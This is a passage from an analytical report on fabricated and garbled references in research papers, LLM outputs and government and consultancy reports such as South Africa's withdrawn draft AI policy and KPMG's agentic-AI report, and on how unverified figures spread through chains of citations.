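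The most likely explanation is that the Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. That might happen if an LLM made up a number that was already in use, or if a publisher's software attached the number of the nearest match. A reader raised this good objection in a comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Most invented references probably have no number, in which case Topaz and colleagues excluded them at the start, together with books and websites.

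The numbers fit this explanation. An average paper in the collection has about 51 references, 39 with an identifier and 12 without. At a rate of 0.27%, each paper would have about 0.14 fabricated references, compared with the 0.005 that Topaz and colleagues found. Fabrication in a little over 1% of the references without an identifier would account for the difference. Strict filters may also explain some of the gap, since the team did not measure how many fabricated references its system missed. False positives in the other audit are a less likely cause, because the students would have found an error close to twentyfold when they checked.

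Zhao and colleagues' rate is therefore probably much closer to the truth for PubMed Central, and the Lancet figure is a minimum. However, the Lancet audit identifies particular papers, which a calculation of excess can't do. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had only one or two fabricated references. But in a 2025 paper on a urological surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. This pattern is typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. As of February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more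 than 98% of the affected papers.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that the audit was "simplistic" because it treats every reference alike. In a literature review, the cited papers are the data, so inventing one is like inventing a result. In other papers, a reference may be incidental. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental journal paper that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. One of the paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the reference.

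Neither audit covers references to grey literature. Zhao and colleagues removed government reports, white papers and news articles before counting, and Topaz and colleagues excluded nearly all such sources because they have no PubMed identifier. Yet more than half of the citations in public comments on AI rules are to websites. Nobody has measured how many references to grey literature are fabricated, which would be hard because no database lists every report from ministries and think tanks.

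### Counting at computer science conferences

Audits of computer science conferences mostly report the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which is always higher than the share of references that are fabricated. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. To keep the work manageable, they considered only references that seemed to cite arXiv or the same family of conferences. Their software found no close match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and they checked these papers by hand.

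Twenty papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) contained a confirmed fabricated reference. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences studied, the share was 3.7%. These figures are minimums, because the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and did not check most references.

Manual checking mattered a great deal, because only one in ten of the papers flagged by the software contained a confirmed fabrication. The chance was about 5% for papers with one flagged reference but 77% for those with four or more, since errors in reading a PDF rarely affect the same paper several times. Similarly, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, reports that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were verifiably fabricated, all of them in recent papers.

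Xu and colleagues used title matching to check the references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues. Their software flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen people took about a month to check by hand. They confirmed invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% from 2025. Some of the invalid references in 2025 are therefore probably ordinary errors of a kind that existed before LLMs.

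*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found much higher rates in accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. It counted a reference as hallucinated if the work did not exist or if its list of authors was substantially wrong. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two such references. Some award-winning papers also had them. Hallucinated references were still usually less than 1% of all references.

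Their definition explains part of the difference, because an audit that compares only titles will accept a real title with invented authors. How thoroughly an audit checks also matters. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the papers accepted there. If Russinovich and colleagues are right, that collection covered only a small part of the problem.

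| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, early 2026 | Work not found, among references with a PubMed identifier | 0.36% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security venues, 2025 | Title not found | 1.61% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all fields, 2025 | Work not found, among the 100 most suspicious publications | About 1.6% |
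| Sakai and colleagues | Three language technology conferences, 2025 | Work not found or details badly wrong, among certain references | 2.59% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Work does not exist or authors substantially wrong | About 5% with two or more |

In the broadest analysis, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, using the company's tool to rank a random sample of more than 4,000 publications by how suspicious they looked, then checking the top 100 by hand. In 65 of these, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in the full sample held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number is probably higher, because the sample came from large publishers with the money to check references, and nobody examined a few hundred other publications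 that the tool had flagged.

A fabricated reference doesn't prove that the authors asked an LLM for sources. Sakai and colleagues point out that people also copy references from Google Scholar and reference-management software, where the false entry may already exist.

### Papers about AI

There seems to be no audit of papers on AI governance or AI safety in particular. The closest is a check of 50 survey papers about LLMs and generative AI, which is most useful as an example of how wrong an audit can be. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in these surveys could not be traced to any work. In November, after a reader questioned the numbers, İlter withdrew that figure and replaced it with 0.14% in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

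The first version extracted references from PDF files. Spaces were lost, so the software attached stray text to the end of valid identifiers, which then failed to work. It also recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to entries in the papers' source files, and none of them was fabricated. The first version also made no comparison with older papers. Zhao and colleagues extracted millions of references from PDFs too, but errors of this kind occur in papers of any year, so subtracting the baseline should remove most of them.

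For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files and checked 9,012 references to scholarly work. Thirteen were fabricated, 11 of them in two papers. İlter gives a 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25% for the fabrication rate, but the calculation treats references as independent. Because a single paper can contribute seven fabrications, the real uncertainty is wider. The sample of 50 papers is also too small to show whether AI surveys do better than arXiv as a whole.

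Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real works. One paired the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a well-known paper, with invented authors and an altered title, so its link led to a real paper. Automatic checks had classed eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones, so only a person who read the entries closely would have caught most of them.

### How often models invent references

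Published papers contain only the fabricated references that authors failed to remove. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured how often LLMs fabricate references in the first place by asking ten models for references on topics in four fields, without letting them search. Newer models have since replaced all ten. Naser looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases and scored each out of 100, with title similarity counting for 60% and authors and year for 20% each. References that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated.

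By that standard, the rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates overstate fabrication. More than half of the "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of 75 of these, and 71 turned out to be real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall share from 42% to 17%. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) lists studies with rates from 18% to 95% and attributes part of the confusion to researchers using different prompts and different definitions of a hallucination.

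Naser's comparisons between models and prompts are more useful than the absolute rates. Every model did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. That is a bad sign for AI policy, where people mostly want recent sources. But models made fewer errors on AI and language technology (26.6% under the strict threshold) than on structural engineering (50.1%), probably because so much AI research is freely available online. No model gave a formal reference unless the prompt asked for one. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5 mini fabricated far less than GPT-4o mini, but Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5 under either threshold.

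Comparing these numbers with the rates in published papers gives a rough estimate of how many references authors take from LLMs without checking. If models invent about one reference in six and 0.39% of arXiv references are fabricated, then a little over 2% of arXiv references came unchecked from an LLM. The true share is probably higher, because models that can search the web invent fewer references. Most of the unchecked references point to real papers, but the authors citing those papers may not have read them. These citations could therefore easily be unsupported, and none of these audits would detect that.

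Naser also trained a classifier to recognise fabricated references from their text alone. It uses 27 features, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Fabricated references tend to list fewer authors, and only 5% contain "et al.", against 22% of real ones. Given one real and one fabricated reference at random, the classifier ranks the fabricated one as more suspicious 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For references from models left out of its training, the average was 83%, and the lowest score was 67%, for Kimi K2.5. Naser trained the classifier with the strict threshold, so it partly detects real papers with garbled details.

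A classifier like this is poorly suited to published papers, where fabricated references are rare. Its scores imply that it catches about 80% of fabricated references and wrongly flags about 20% of real ones. At those rates, if 30 of 10,000 published references were fabricated, it would catch 24 and wrongly flag almost 2,000 real ones. In a chatbot's raw answers, where one reference in six is fabricated, almost half of the classifier's flags would be correct.

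## What have checks of government and consultancy reports found?

Journalists, academics and a company that sells checking software have found invented, garbled or unsupported references in a national AI policy, in consultancy reports and in submissions to parliaments. They usually checked a document because something about it seemed wrong, so the cases don't show how common these faults are. South Africa's draft AI policy cited articles that don't exist, while a KPMG report on AI agents mostly cited real web pages under the wrong titles, and many of those pages didn't support what KPMG wrote.

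### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026, after Cabinet approval, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national AI policy for public comment. The 86-page draft proposed several new bodies, including an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and an insurance "superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI.

According to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. A day later, News24 published *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). Its reporters had checked the draft's 67 references by searching for the journals and articles, and had asked journal editors about some they couldn't find. At least six references were made up. One cited an "AI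 Policy Journal" that the reporters could find no trace of. Others named real journals, with volume and page numbers. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* told the reporters that the journal had not published the cited article and that nobody with the first author's surname had ever written for it.

At least six of the 67 references were fictitious, but News24 could not establish the exact number. The fictitious share of the academic references is even less certain, because News24 didn't publish a count of them. Some of the 67 were to submissions the government had received, or to other material that didn't claim to be a journal article. Six of 67 is 9%, but DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives "at least 10%" of the academic references. That would be right if no more than 60 of the 67 were academic, which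 is plausible. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* calls all 67 academic and says the journals were real, but the "AI Policy Journal" was not.

The department at first described the problem as "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. But Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. In a statement carried by SAnews, the government's news service, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (*Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

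The minister and his officials gave more details to a parliamentary committee on 26 May, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy document without disclosing it. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. But when the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references in the policy had come from that document, she would not confirm it.

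The references make a straight copy of the Chilean text unlikely. News24 printed five of them, and all five titles mention Africa or South Africa, as in "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa". A Chilean government document would have little reason to cite these. An LLM might have invented them while adapting the Chilean text, but there is no public evidence of this. The officials' admission covers only editing, so it does not establish The Next Web's headline claim that South Africa "used AI to write its AI policy".

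Checking a small random sample of the 67 references would probably have revealed the problem. If exactly six were invented, a sample of ten had a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 had an 89% chance. The draft went through several rounds of drafting and review and then through the Cabinet, but Malatsi conceded that internal checks had flagged nothing before News24 published its story. He told the committee that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

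He also appointed seven unpaid outside experts to advise on a new draft. In May the department planned to publish it for comment in January 2027. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that by late October the Cabinet was due to receive it by March 2027, with public comment after that. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in November the officials redrafting it told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. If the March date holds, the policy will return to the Cabinet about a year after it was first approved there. The experts are also reviewing the policy's positions, so the references aren't the only reason for the delay.

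TechCentral notes that another South African department had suspended staff less than a week earlier, also over fabricated references in a document that the Cabinet had approved.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates the member firms of the accounting and consulting network, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. (Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The report combines an annual study of customer experience with short case studies of companies in many countries. All 45 of its citations belong to those case studies.

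GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checked every one. GPTZero sells an AI-text detector and a tool for checking citations, and it sorted the 45 into three groups:

- Five correctly pointed to a real source.
- Another 28 seemed to point to a real source but got its title wrong, and often its author or date too.
- The other 12 were too vague for GPTZero to tell which source KPMG meant, or whether there was one.

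Even the first group is generous, since GPTZero's own notes record a wrong year or author for three of the five.

GPTZero labelled 16 of the 28 citations in the second group "hallucination" and was unsure about the other 12. For example, KPMG's list includes a work called "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications", credited to the railway company JR East. The closest match is a 2019 press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", which doesn't mention AI.

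GPTZero has not shown that any of the 45 citations is fabricated. It found a probable original for each of the 28 in the second group and suggested possible originals for the 12 vague citations. GPTZero does call 40 of the 45 *titles* "fake", but shortening this to "40 fake citations" would wrongly imply that the sources are missing, when the finding is that the titles are garbled. The mistake is easy to make because GPTZero counts a citation as hallucinated if an LLM probably garbled it, even when the source is real.

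GPTZero has a commercial interest in a broad definition of "hallucination", and its article ends by inviting readers to try the checking tool. The article includes no response from KPMG. In its favour, GPTZero published a verdict on every citation, usually with a reason, so readers can dispute individual verdicts. It also applied a stricter definition here than it does to academic papers.

The more damaging part of the article deals with a separate question, which is whether the sources support KPMG's case studies. GPTZero compared the two for the 33 citations whose source it could identify. Setting those results against its first set of verdicts gives this table:

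| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Citations | Source supports the text | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Unable to determine | 12 | – | – | – |

Fourteen of the 33 sources (42%) did not support the text, about five times the rate of serious errors that Baethge and Jergas estimated for medical papers. Only one of the five correctly cited sources fully supported what KPMG wrote, while six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to pages that did support the text. Checking titles alone would therefore have shown that the report had problems, but would have done little to show which case studies to distrust.

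Typically, KPMG described a company as using AI agents, but the source mentioned none. In one case the source did mention agents, but they were human customer-service staff at the Dutch telecoms firm KPN. In another, KPMG said the Austrian electricity company Verbund had agents that manage household appliances and electric cars. The closest source is a press release about Verbund's venture-capital arm investing in a Swedish start-up that works with commercial and industrial customers.

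Some of GPTZero's judgements are weaker than others. It marked a citation about Mercedes-Benz down to "partial support" because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but that doesn't affect whether the source agrees with the text. It also called the claims about JR East's AI agents "probably fabricated" because the cited press release is from 2019, before such products were sold. The date shows that the citation can't support the claims, but the railway could have bought AI agents since. GPTZero gives a better example of a false claim, from a passage without a footnote. KPMG describes "Sara", from the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that can change passengers' flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a robot, introduced in 2023, that can't change bookings.

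The evidence that an LLM caused these errors is circumstantial. GPTZero argues that a person would not repeatedly reword titles or mistake the subject of an article for its author. Nine citations near the end of the list, including four of the five correct ones, follow a different format, which suggests that someone made them with a better tool or edited them by hand. It is reasonable to infer that an LLM was involved, but nobody at KPMG has confirmed this, whereas South African officials confirmed using ChatGPT.

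### Other governments and consultancies

Deloitte's case is better documented because the firm issued a correction. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review for which it had paid Deloitte about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, recognised that some of the academic works it cited did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte replaced the report with a version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and it repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

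Later that year *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in another Deloitte report, a plan for the Canadian province's health workforce. Deloitte again stood by its recommendations.

The news site NOTUS found in May 2025 that a White House commission's report on children's health cited several studies that did not exist. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", but formatting mistakes that garble a title or break a link don't explain citations to nonexistent studies. GPTZero expects KPMG's defenders to say the same as Leavitt, and that explanation fits KPMG's case somewhat better, since most of its sources can be found.

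In a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 26 of the 492 footnotes (5%) were wrong. This figure shouldn't be ranked against the 9% or more found in South Africa or the 89% of titles at KPMG, because the three checks counted different things. The ENISA count could include dead links, whereas News24 counted only works in the South African case that it was confident did not exist, and GPTZero counted KPMG titles based on their wording.

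The body that commissioned such a report is usually responsible for getting it fixed. When Retraction Watch raised a problem with a reference in a KPMG report for Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, the council said it would work with KPMG to correct it. KPMG had not yet contacted the council about the problem.

### Submissions to Australian parliaments

*The Guardian* checked research documents submitted to Australia's parliament and found at least 39 with serious faults, according to Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026). That total includes both documents that summarised scientific research incorrectly and documents that invented references. A professor of regulation at the Australian National University warned that members of parliament might "make decisions based on evidence that doesn't exist" (translated from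 Pieuvre's French).

Other Australian inquiries have had similar trouble. Downie (2026) reports in *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* that some of the 247 written submissions to a Senate committee investigating misinformation about climate and energy contained fake AI-generated content.

The clearest account of a check comes from South Australia, though it was given by a political opponent of the person involved. In a speech recorded by the Parliament of South Australia (2025), the opponent said that Frank Pangallo, a politician, had given a committee a list of references to support his claims about an algal bloom and urged government agencies to review them. Scientists at the state's research institute and other agencies reportedly searched extensively and could not find the papers. According to the speech, Pangallo first blamed an administrative error, then his staff, and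 finally admitted that he had used an AI application to compile the list.

The agencies searched because a politician had challenged them to, and few submissions get that much attention. Showing that each paper on a list doesn't exist can take an expert hours, even when an LLM made up the list in a few seconds.

An official named Pye, quoted in iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*, advised against rejecting submissions just because they seem AI-written. The article concerns an earlier case, when the Australian parliament had no routine tool for spotting AI text. Pye hoped for one, but he also thought that AI could help people "who don't necessarily have the tools" to make a submission. He has a good point, because a text detector would flag an accurate letter with no citations from a parent who used ChatGPT to describe a problem at a school, but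 would miss an invented study in a submission that a lobbyist wrote without AI.

### Why the cases give no rate

These cases don't show how common invented sources are in official documents, because they are not a random sample. The reports were checked after an outsider noticed an odd title or a search program picked them out. GPTZero found the KPMG report through what it calls an automated search pipeline, but does not say how many reports the pipeline examined. If it flagged ten reports, that would mean a serious problem among consultancies if it had examined 50, but would mean most of them are doing well if it had examined 50,000.

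Media attention also affects which cases become known. An AI policy that cites papers invented by AI makes a good news story, and reporters now know to look for more. A fisheries ministry could make the same mistake in a technical annex without anyone noticing. So there are probably more faulty documents than the known cases suggest, and AI policy and large consulting firms probably account for a smaller share of them.

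The cases are an equally poor guide to how well internal review works. In South Africa and at the consultancies, outsiders found the errors after publication. Newspapers don't report the fake references that reviewers remove from drafts, so the cases don't show how often reviewers fail.

People also make these mistakes without an LLM, as the spread of Elsevier's made-up example showed. The South African officials admitted using ChatGPT and Deloitte disclosed its use of a model, so an LLM is a likely cause in both cases. When the only evidence is a strange title, an LLM is one of several possible causes, including bad translation and careless copying. The Chilean document shows how translation could mislead a checker. If someone translates the title of a real Spanish article into English, a search for the translated title may well find nothing.

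### When the conclusions survive

Governments and firms caught with fabricated references often answer that the substance is unaffected. Dludla reports that Malatsi admitted a "massive oversight" but said much of the South African policy's content had not faced significant challenge. He may be right. Whether a country should have an AI ombudsperson depends mostly on its institutions and what its citizens want, and an article in a philosophy journal would not settle it. The sharper criticisms of the draft would apply even if all 67 of its sources were genuine. DLA Piper, a law firm, asked who would pay for the superfund and who would count as an "AI professional".

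But if a department can delete six sources without changing anything else, those sources were not supporting anything. The authors may have had other evidence and added references for show, or they may have decided on the policy first. Either way, a reader who took the long reference list as a sign of research was misled, and would have been even if every entry had been real.

The defence is also weaker for some documents than for others. KPMG's case studies make factual claims about what companies do, and readers have little reason to believe them without a supporting source. The same is true of literature reviews. For a policy proposal, it matters which recommendations depend on which sources. Checkers seldom publish this information, and News24 did not report which passages of the draft relied on the six invented articles.

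Correcting a false reference does not settle this either, because the author has to find a real source that agrees with a sentence already on the page. Such a search favours studies that support the sentence over those that contradict it. The South African panel, to its credit, has a wider job. Its members can assess the evidence, challenge the policy's positions and recommend removing material.

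### What a sampled audit would need

To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need a random sample from a complete list of one kind of document, such as every policy paper a set of ministries published in 2026. Overton's index of policy documents could provide such a list, although it covers some countries better than others. Reports by ministries, think tanks and consultancies would each need a separate sample, because their reviewers and citation habits differ.

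The sample would have to be fairly large. If auditors checked 500 reports and found a fabricated reference in ten of them, or 2%, the true share could easily be between about 1% and 3.6%. At 60 references each, those reports would contain 30,000 references. When Zhao and colleagues matched references in research papers against databases, 4.9% failed the first step. The same share here would leave about 1,500 to look up by hand, which would take one person nine or ten months at the speed of the sixteen people who checked 2,530 references for Xu and colleagues. The number to look up would actually be higher, because grey documents cite other grey documents, which the databases often lack.

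A comparison with older reports is essential but difficult. Ministries reorganise their websites and think tanks close, so many genuine sources cited in a 2019 report have since disappeared. An auditor who searched only the live web would overestimate the baseline rate of fabricated sources and might conclude that nothing had changed since ChatGPT. Auditors could reduce this error by searching web archives and library catalogues, and by asking the supposed publishers, as News24 did with journal editors.

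The auditors would also have to decide in advance how to classify references they cannot resolve. In KPMG's case, the share of fabricated references is 0% if the 12 vague citations count as genuine and 27% if they count as fabricated. They should report unresolved references separately from works that don't exist and real works with garbled details. Ideally, two people would classify each doubtful reference without knowing who published the report or when.

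Even then, the audit would measure only whether sources exist. Reading the sources to see whether they support the text would be too slow for all 30,000 references, but feasible for a sample of 1,000, with two picked at random from each report. Judging by KPMG's 14 unsupported citations out of 33, this smaller check could be more informative.

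## How does an unverified number become an accepted one?

An unverified number becomes accepted when enough documents repeat it, each citing another. For example, a researcher might survey 200 companies at a technology fair and report that 40% of them have tried AI in at least one department. A newsletter might then shorten this to "40% of companies use AI". If a think tank cites the newsletter, a ministry cites the think tank, and other governments cite the ministry, the number will seem to come from a government, even though the evidence for it is still the survey at the fair.

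Only the newsletter misreported its source, so an auditor who compared each document with the one it cites would find no other fault. The think tank's report does contain the number, so an official who looks it up there may reasonably stop checking. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies* calls it secondary citation when a writer cites a paper for a fact that the paper took from somewhere else.

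### How four reviews spread a belief

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped how a belief spread through research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists thought that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscle too. Greenberg collected statements about this belief from English-language papers listed in PubMed up to October 2007, and found 242 papers that discussed it, with 675 citations about it. Of these, 636 supported the belief, 21 were critical and 18 were neutral.

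The experiments were much less one-sided. Greenberg compared ten papers that had looked for β amyloid or related molecules in patients' muscle. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The six included papers from three independent laboratories, which together had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments.

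Greenberg calls this citation bias. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones, so later authors seem to have avoided unwelcome results rather than particular people. That laboratory's researchers never cited one of their own critical papers again, although they cited other experiments on the subject 104 times.

Review articles then spread the belief without adding data, which Greenberg calls amplification. He measured it by counting citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If a review cites four experiments and ten papers cite the review, 40 paths lead from those papers to the experiments. If a second review cites the ten papers and 20 more papers cite that review, those 20 papers add another 800 paths without any new experiments.

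Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold, while supportive citation paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. Paths multiply quickly in any literature where papers cite each other, so these totals are less dramatic than they sound. More tellingly, 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. A newcomer who read those reviews would have learned the belief and probably never heard of the evidence against it.

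Greenberg also named several ways in which a citation can misrepresent its source:

| Term | What the writer does | Example from the myositis papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirming the belief, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two |
| Citation transmutation | Cites a hypothesis as a fact | One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it as showing that they come before other damage |
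| Dead end citation | Cites a paper that says nothing on the point | Nine of the 37 citations for the claim that the protein builds up first |
| Back door invention | Cites a conference abstract as if it were a full paper | Seven papers did this, with 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

All of these are unsupported citations, and some did lasting damage. Within ten years, the three citations that misread the study of five patients had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. KPMG's report on AI agents had the same kinds of faults. Transmutation is probably the most common way statistics go wrong, because a writer only has to leave out "may", "in our sample" or "according to the companies themselves".

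The distortions also appeared in funded grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or one of the faults in the table, and some used a faulty citation to justify the funding request.

He suggests that the belief spread through an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of acting on what they know themselves. This can make sense for each person, because nobody has time to repeat every experiment and funders want a strong hypothesis based on the published literature. But each person who joins adds a citation without adding new information, so 200 papers that agree may provide little more evidence than the first four.

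To test how much the omissions mattered, Greenberg simulated a version of the network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then ranked among the most authoritative. His study does not show that the belief is false, since he did no experiments on muscle. It also covers only one case, and one person classified most of the citations, while a colleague checked 17% of the papers.

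The pattern has also turned up in surgical research. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the citations in 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations, while the operation's supporters cited each other heavily. The paper calls these supporters "believers", so it is hardly neutral, but readers can check its citation counts.

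### How much checking would be enough?

Occasional checking does little because errors can accumulate each time a number is repeated. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8.0% of quotations and references in medical papers are seriously wrong. If each repetition independently has that chance of introducing a serious error, a number repeated five times has a 34% chance of picking up at least one (1 − 0.92⁵).

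An error tends to stay in a chain of citations once it enters. If one writer in ten checks the original source, and those who check always catch the error, it has a 59% chance of surviving five hand-offs (0.9⁵). If half of them check, the chance falls to 3%.

A single chain of citations understates how far an error spreads, because several documents usually cite the same report. Suppose three new documents cite each document that repeats the error. With no checking, the fourth round of citations produces 81 new copies. If one writer in ten checks the number and leaves it out, that round still produces about 53 (2.7⁴). Even if half of the writers check, it produces about five, more than any earlier round. The number of new copies shrinks each round only if more than two-thirds of writers check the original.

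Few writers check a number carefully before repeating it, and those who discover that it is wrong usually drop it without saying so. The documents that repeat the number are therefore mostly by people who did not check it or did not notice the error, and a reader who counts them will think the number has wide support.

Where a number is checked matters a great deal. In the technology fair example, one careful person at the think tank could have kept the number out of every later document. In Greenberg's network, correcting four reviews would have affected nearly every citation path. A widely cited report therefore deserves much closer checking than a typical one, even though its popularity makes readers less inclined to check it.

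### Forty per cent of what?

Research on AI policy citations contains a number that may have changed meaning when one paper cited another. Tran and colleagues found that 41.9% of research citations in public comments on AI were to preprints. They compare this with a 2025 paper by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, which they say found that the citation of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. Tran and colleagues conclude that the two rates are nearly identical.

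*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), an earlier paper by Suh with other co-authors, suggests that the 40% measures something else. Suh, Bang and Han searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy" and counted how many cited at least one arXiv preprint. In the United States, the number rose from three of 108 papers (2.78%) in 2015 to 580 of 1,535 (37.78%) in 2024. The paper states that it does not focus on "official policy documents or government publications".

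Suh and Byrne's paper covers the same ten years as the earlier study and almost the same regions (the US, the UK and EU, and South Korea). In the earlier study's tables, the American, European and South Korean papers together give 3.7% for 2015 and 38.5% for 2024, close to the 5% and 40% that Tran and colleagues quote. So Suh and Byrne probably also counted academic papers about AI policy. If so, "AI policy documents" is the wrong description, and the figure is not evidence of what governments cite.

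The comparison would then also confuse the share of papers that cite a preprint with the share of citations that are to preprints. If 40 of 100 papers cite one preprint each, and every paper has 50 references, then 40% of papers cite a preprint, but only 40 of the 5,000 citations (0.8%) are to preprints. If the same 40 papers cite 25 preprints each, the share of papers stays at 40%, but the share of citations rises to 20%. So we can infer very little about the share of citations from a study that finds 40% of papers citing at least one preprint, and the closeness of that figure to Tran and colleagues' 41.9% would be a coincidence.

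A smaller difference is that Suh and colleagues counted only arXiv preprints, whereas Tran and colleagues counted any paper that had not passed peer review when it was cited. The keyword search may also have returned unrelated papers, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Papers about such rules often cite arXiv but have nothing to do with government.

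*Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, a 2026 study of articles in long-established journals, offers a fairer comparison. It found that nearly one in five articles cited at least one preprint in 2021, the peak year. Suh and colleagues' American figure for 2021 is 43.58%. Both figures count papers that cite at least one preprint, although the 2026 study covers six preprint servers and Suh and colleagues cover only one. Academic papers on AI policy seem to cite preprints more often than journal articles in general do.

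Suh and colleagues' paper also contains conflicting numbers that a later writer could pick up. The American share for 2018 is 31.36% in its table, which matches the counts beside it (106 of 338), but about 10.5% in the text. The European share for 2024 is 38.43% in the table and 48.1% in the text. The American share peaked at 50.37% in 2023, so someone who starts from the 10.5% in the text could report a nearly fivefold rise in five years, whereas the table shows a rise of about 60%.

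None of this affects Tran and colleagues' own results, which do not depend on the comparison. But a policy brief could easily cite their paper for the statement that "40% of citations in AI policy documents are to preprints". Anyone who checked the paper would find both the number and the phrase "AI policy documents", and would have to open another study to learn what had been counted.

### Seven weeks in a briefing for Congress

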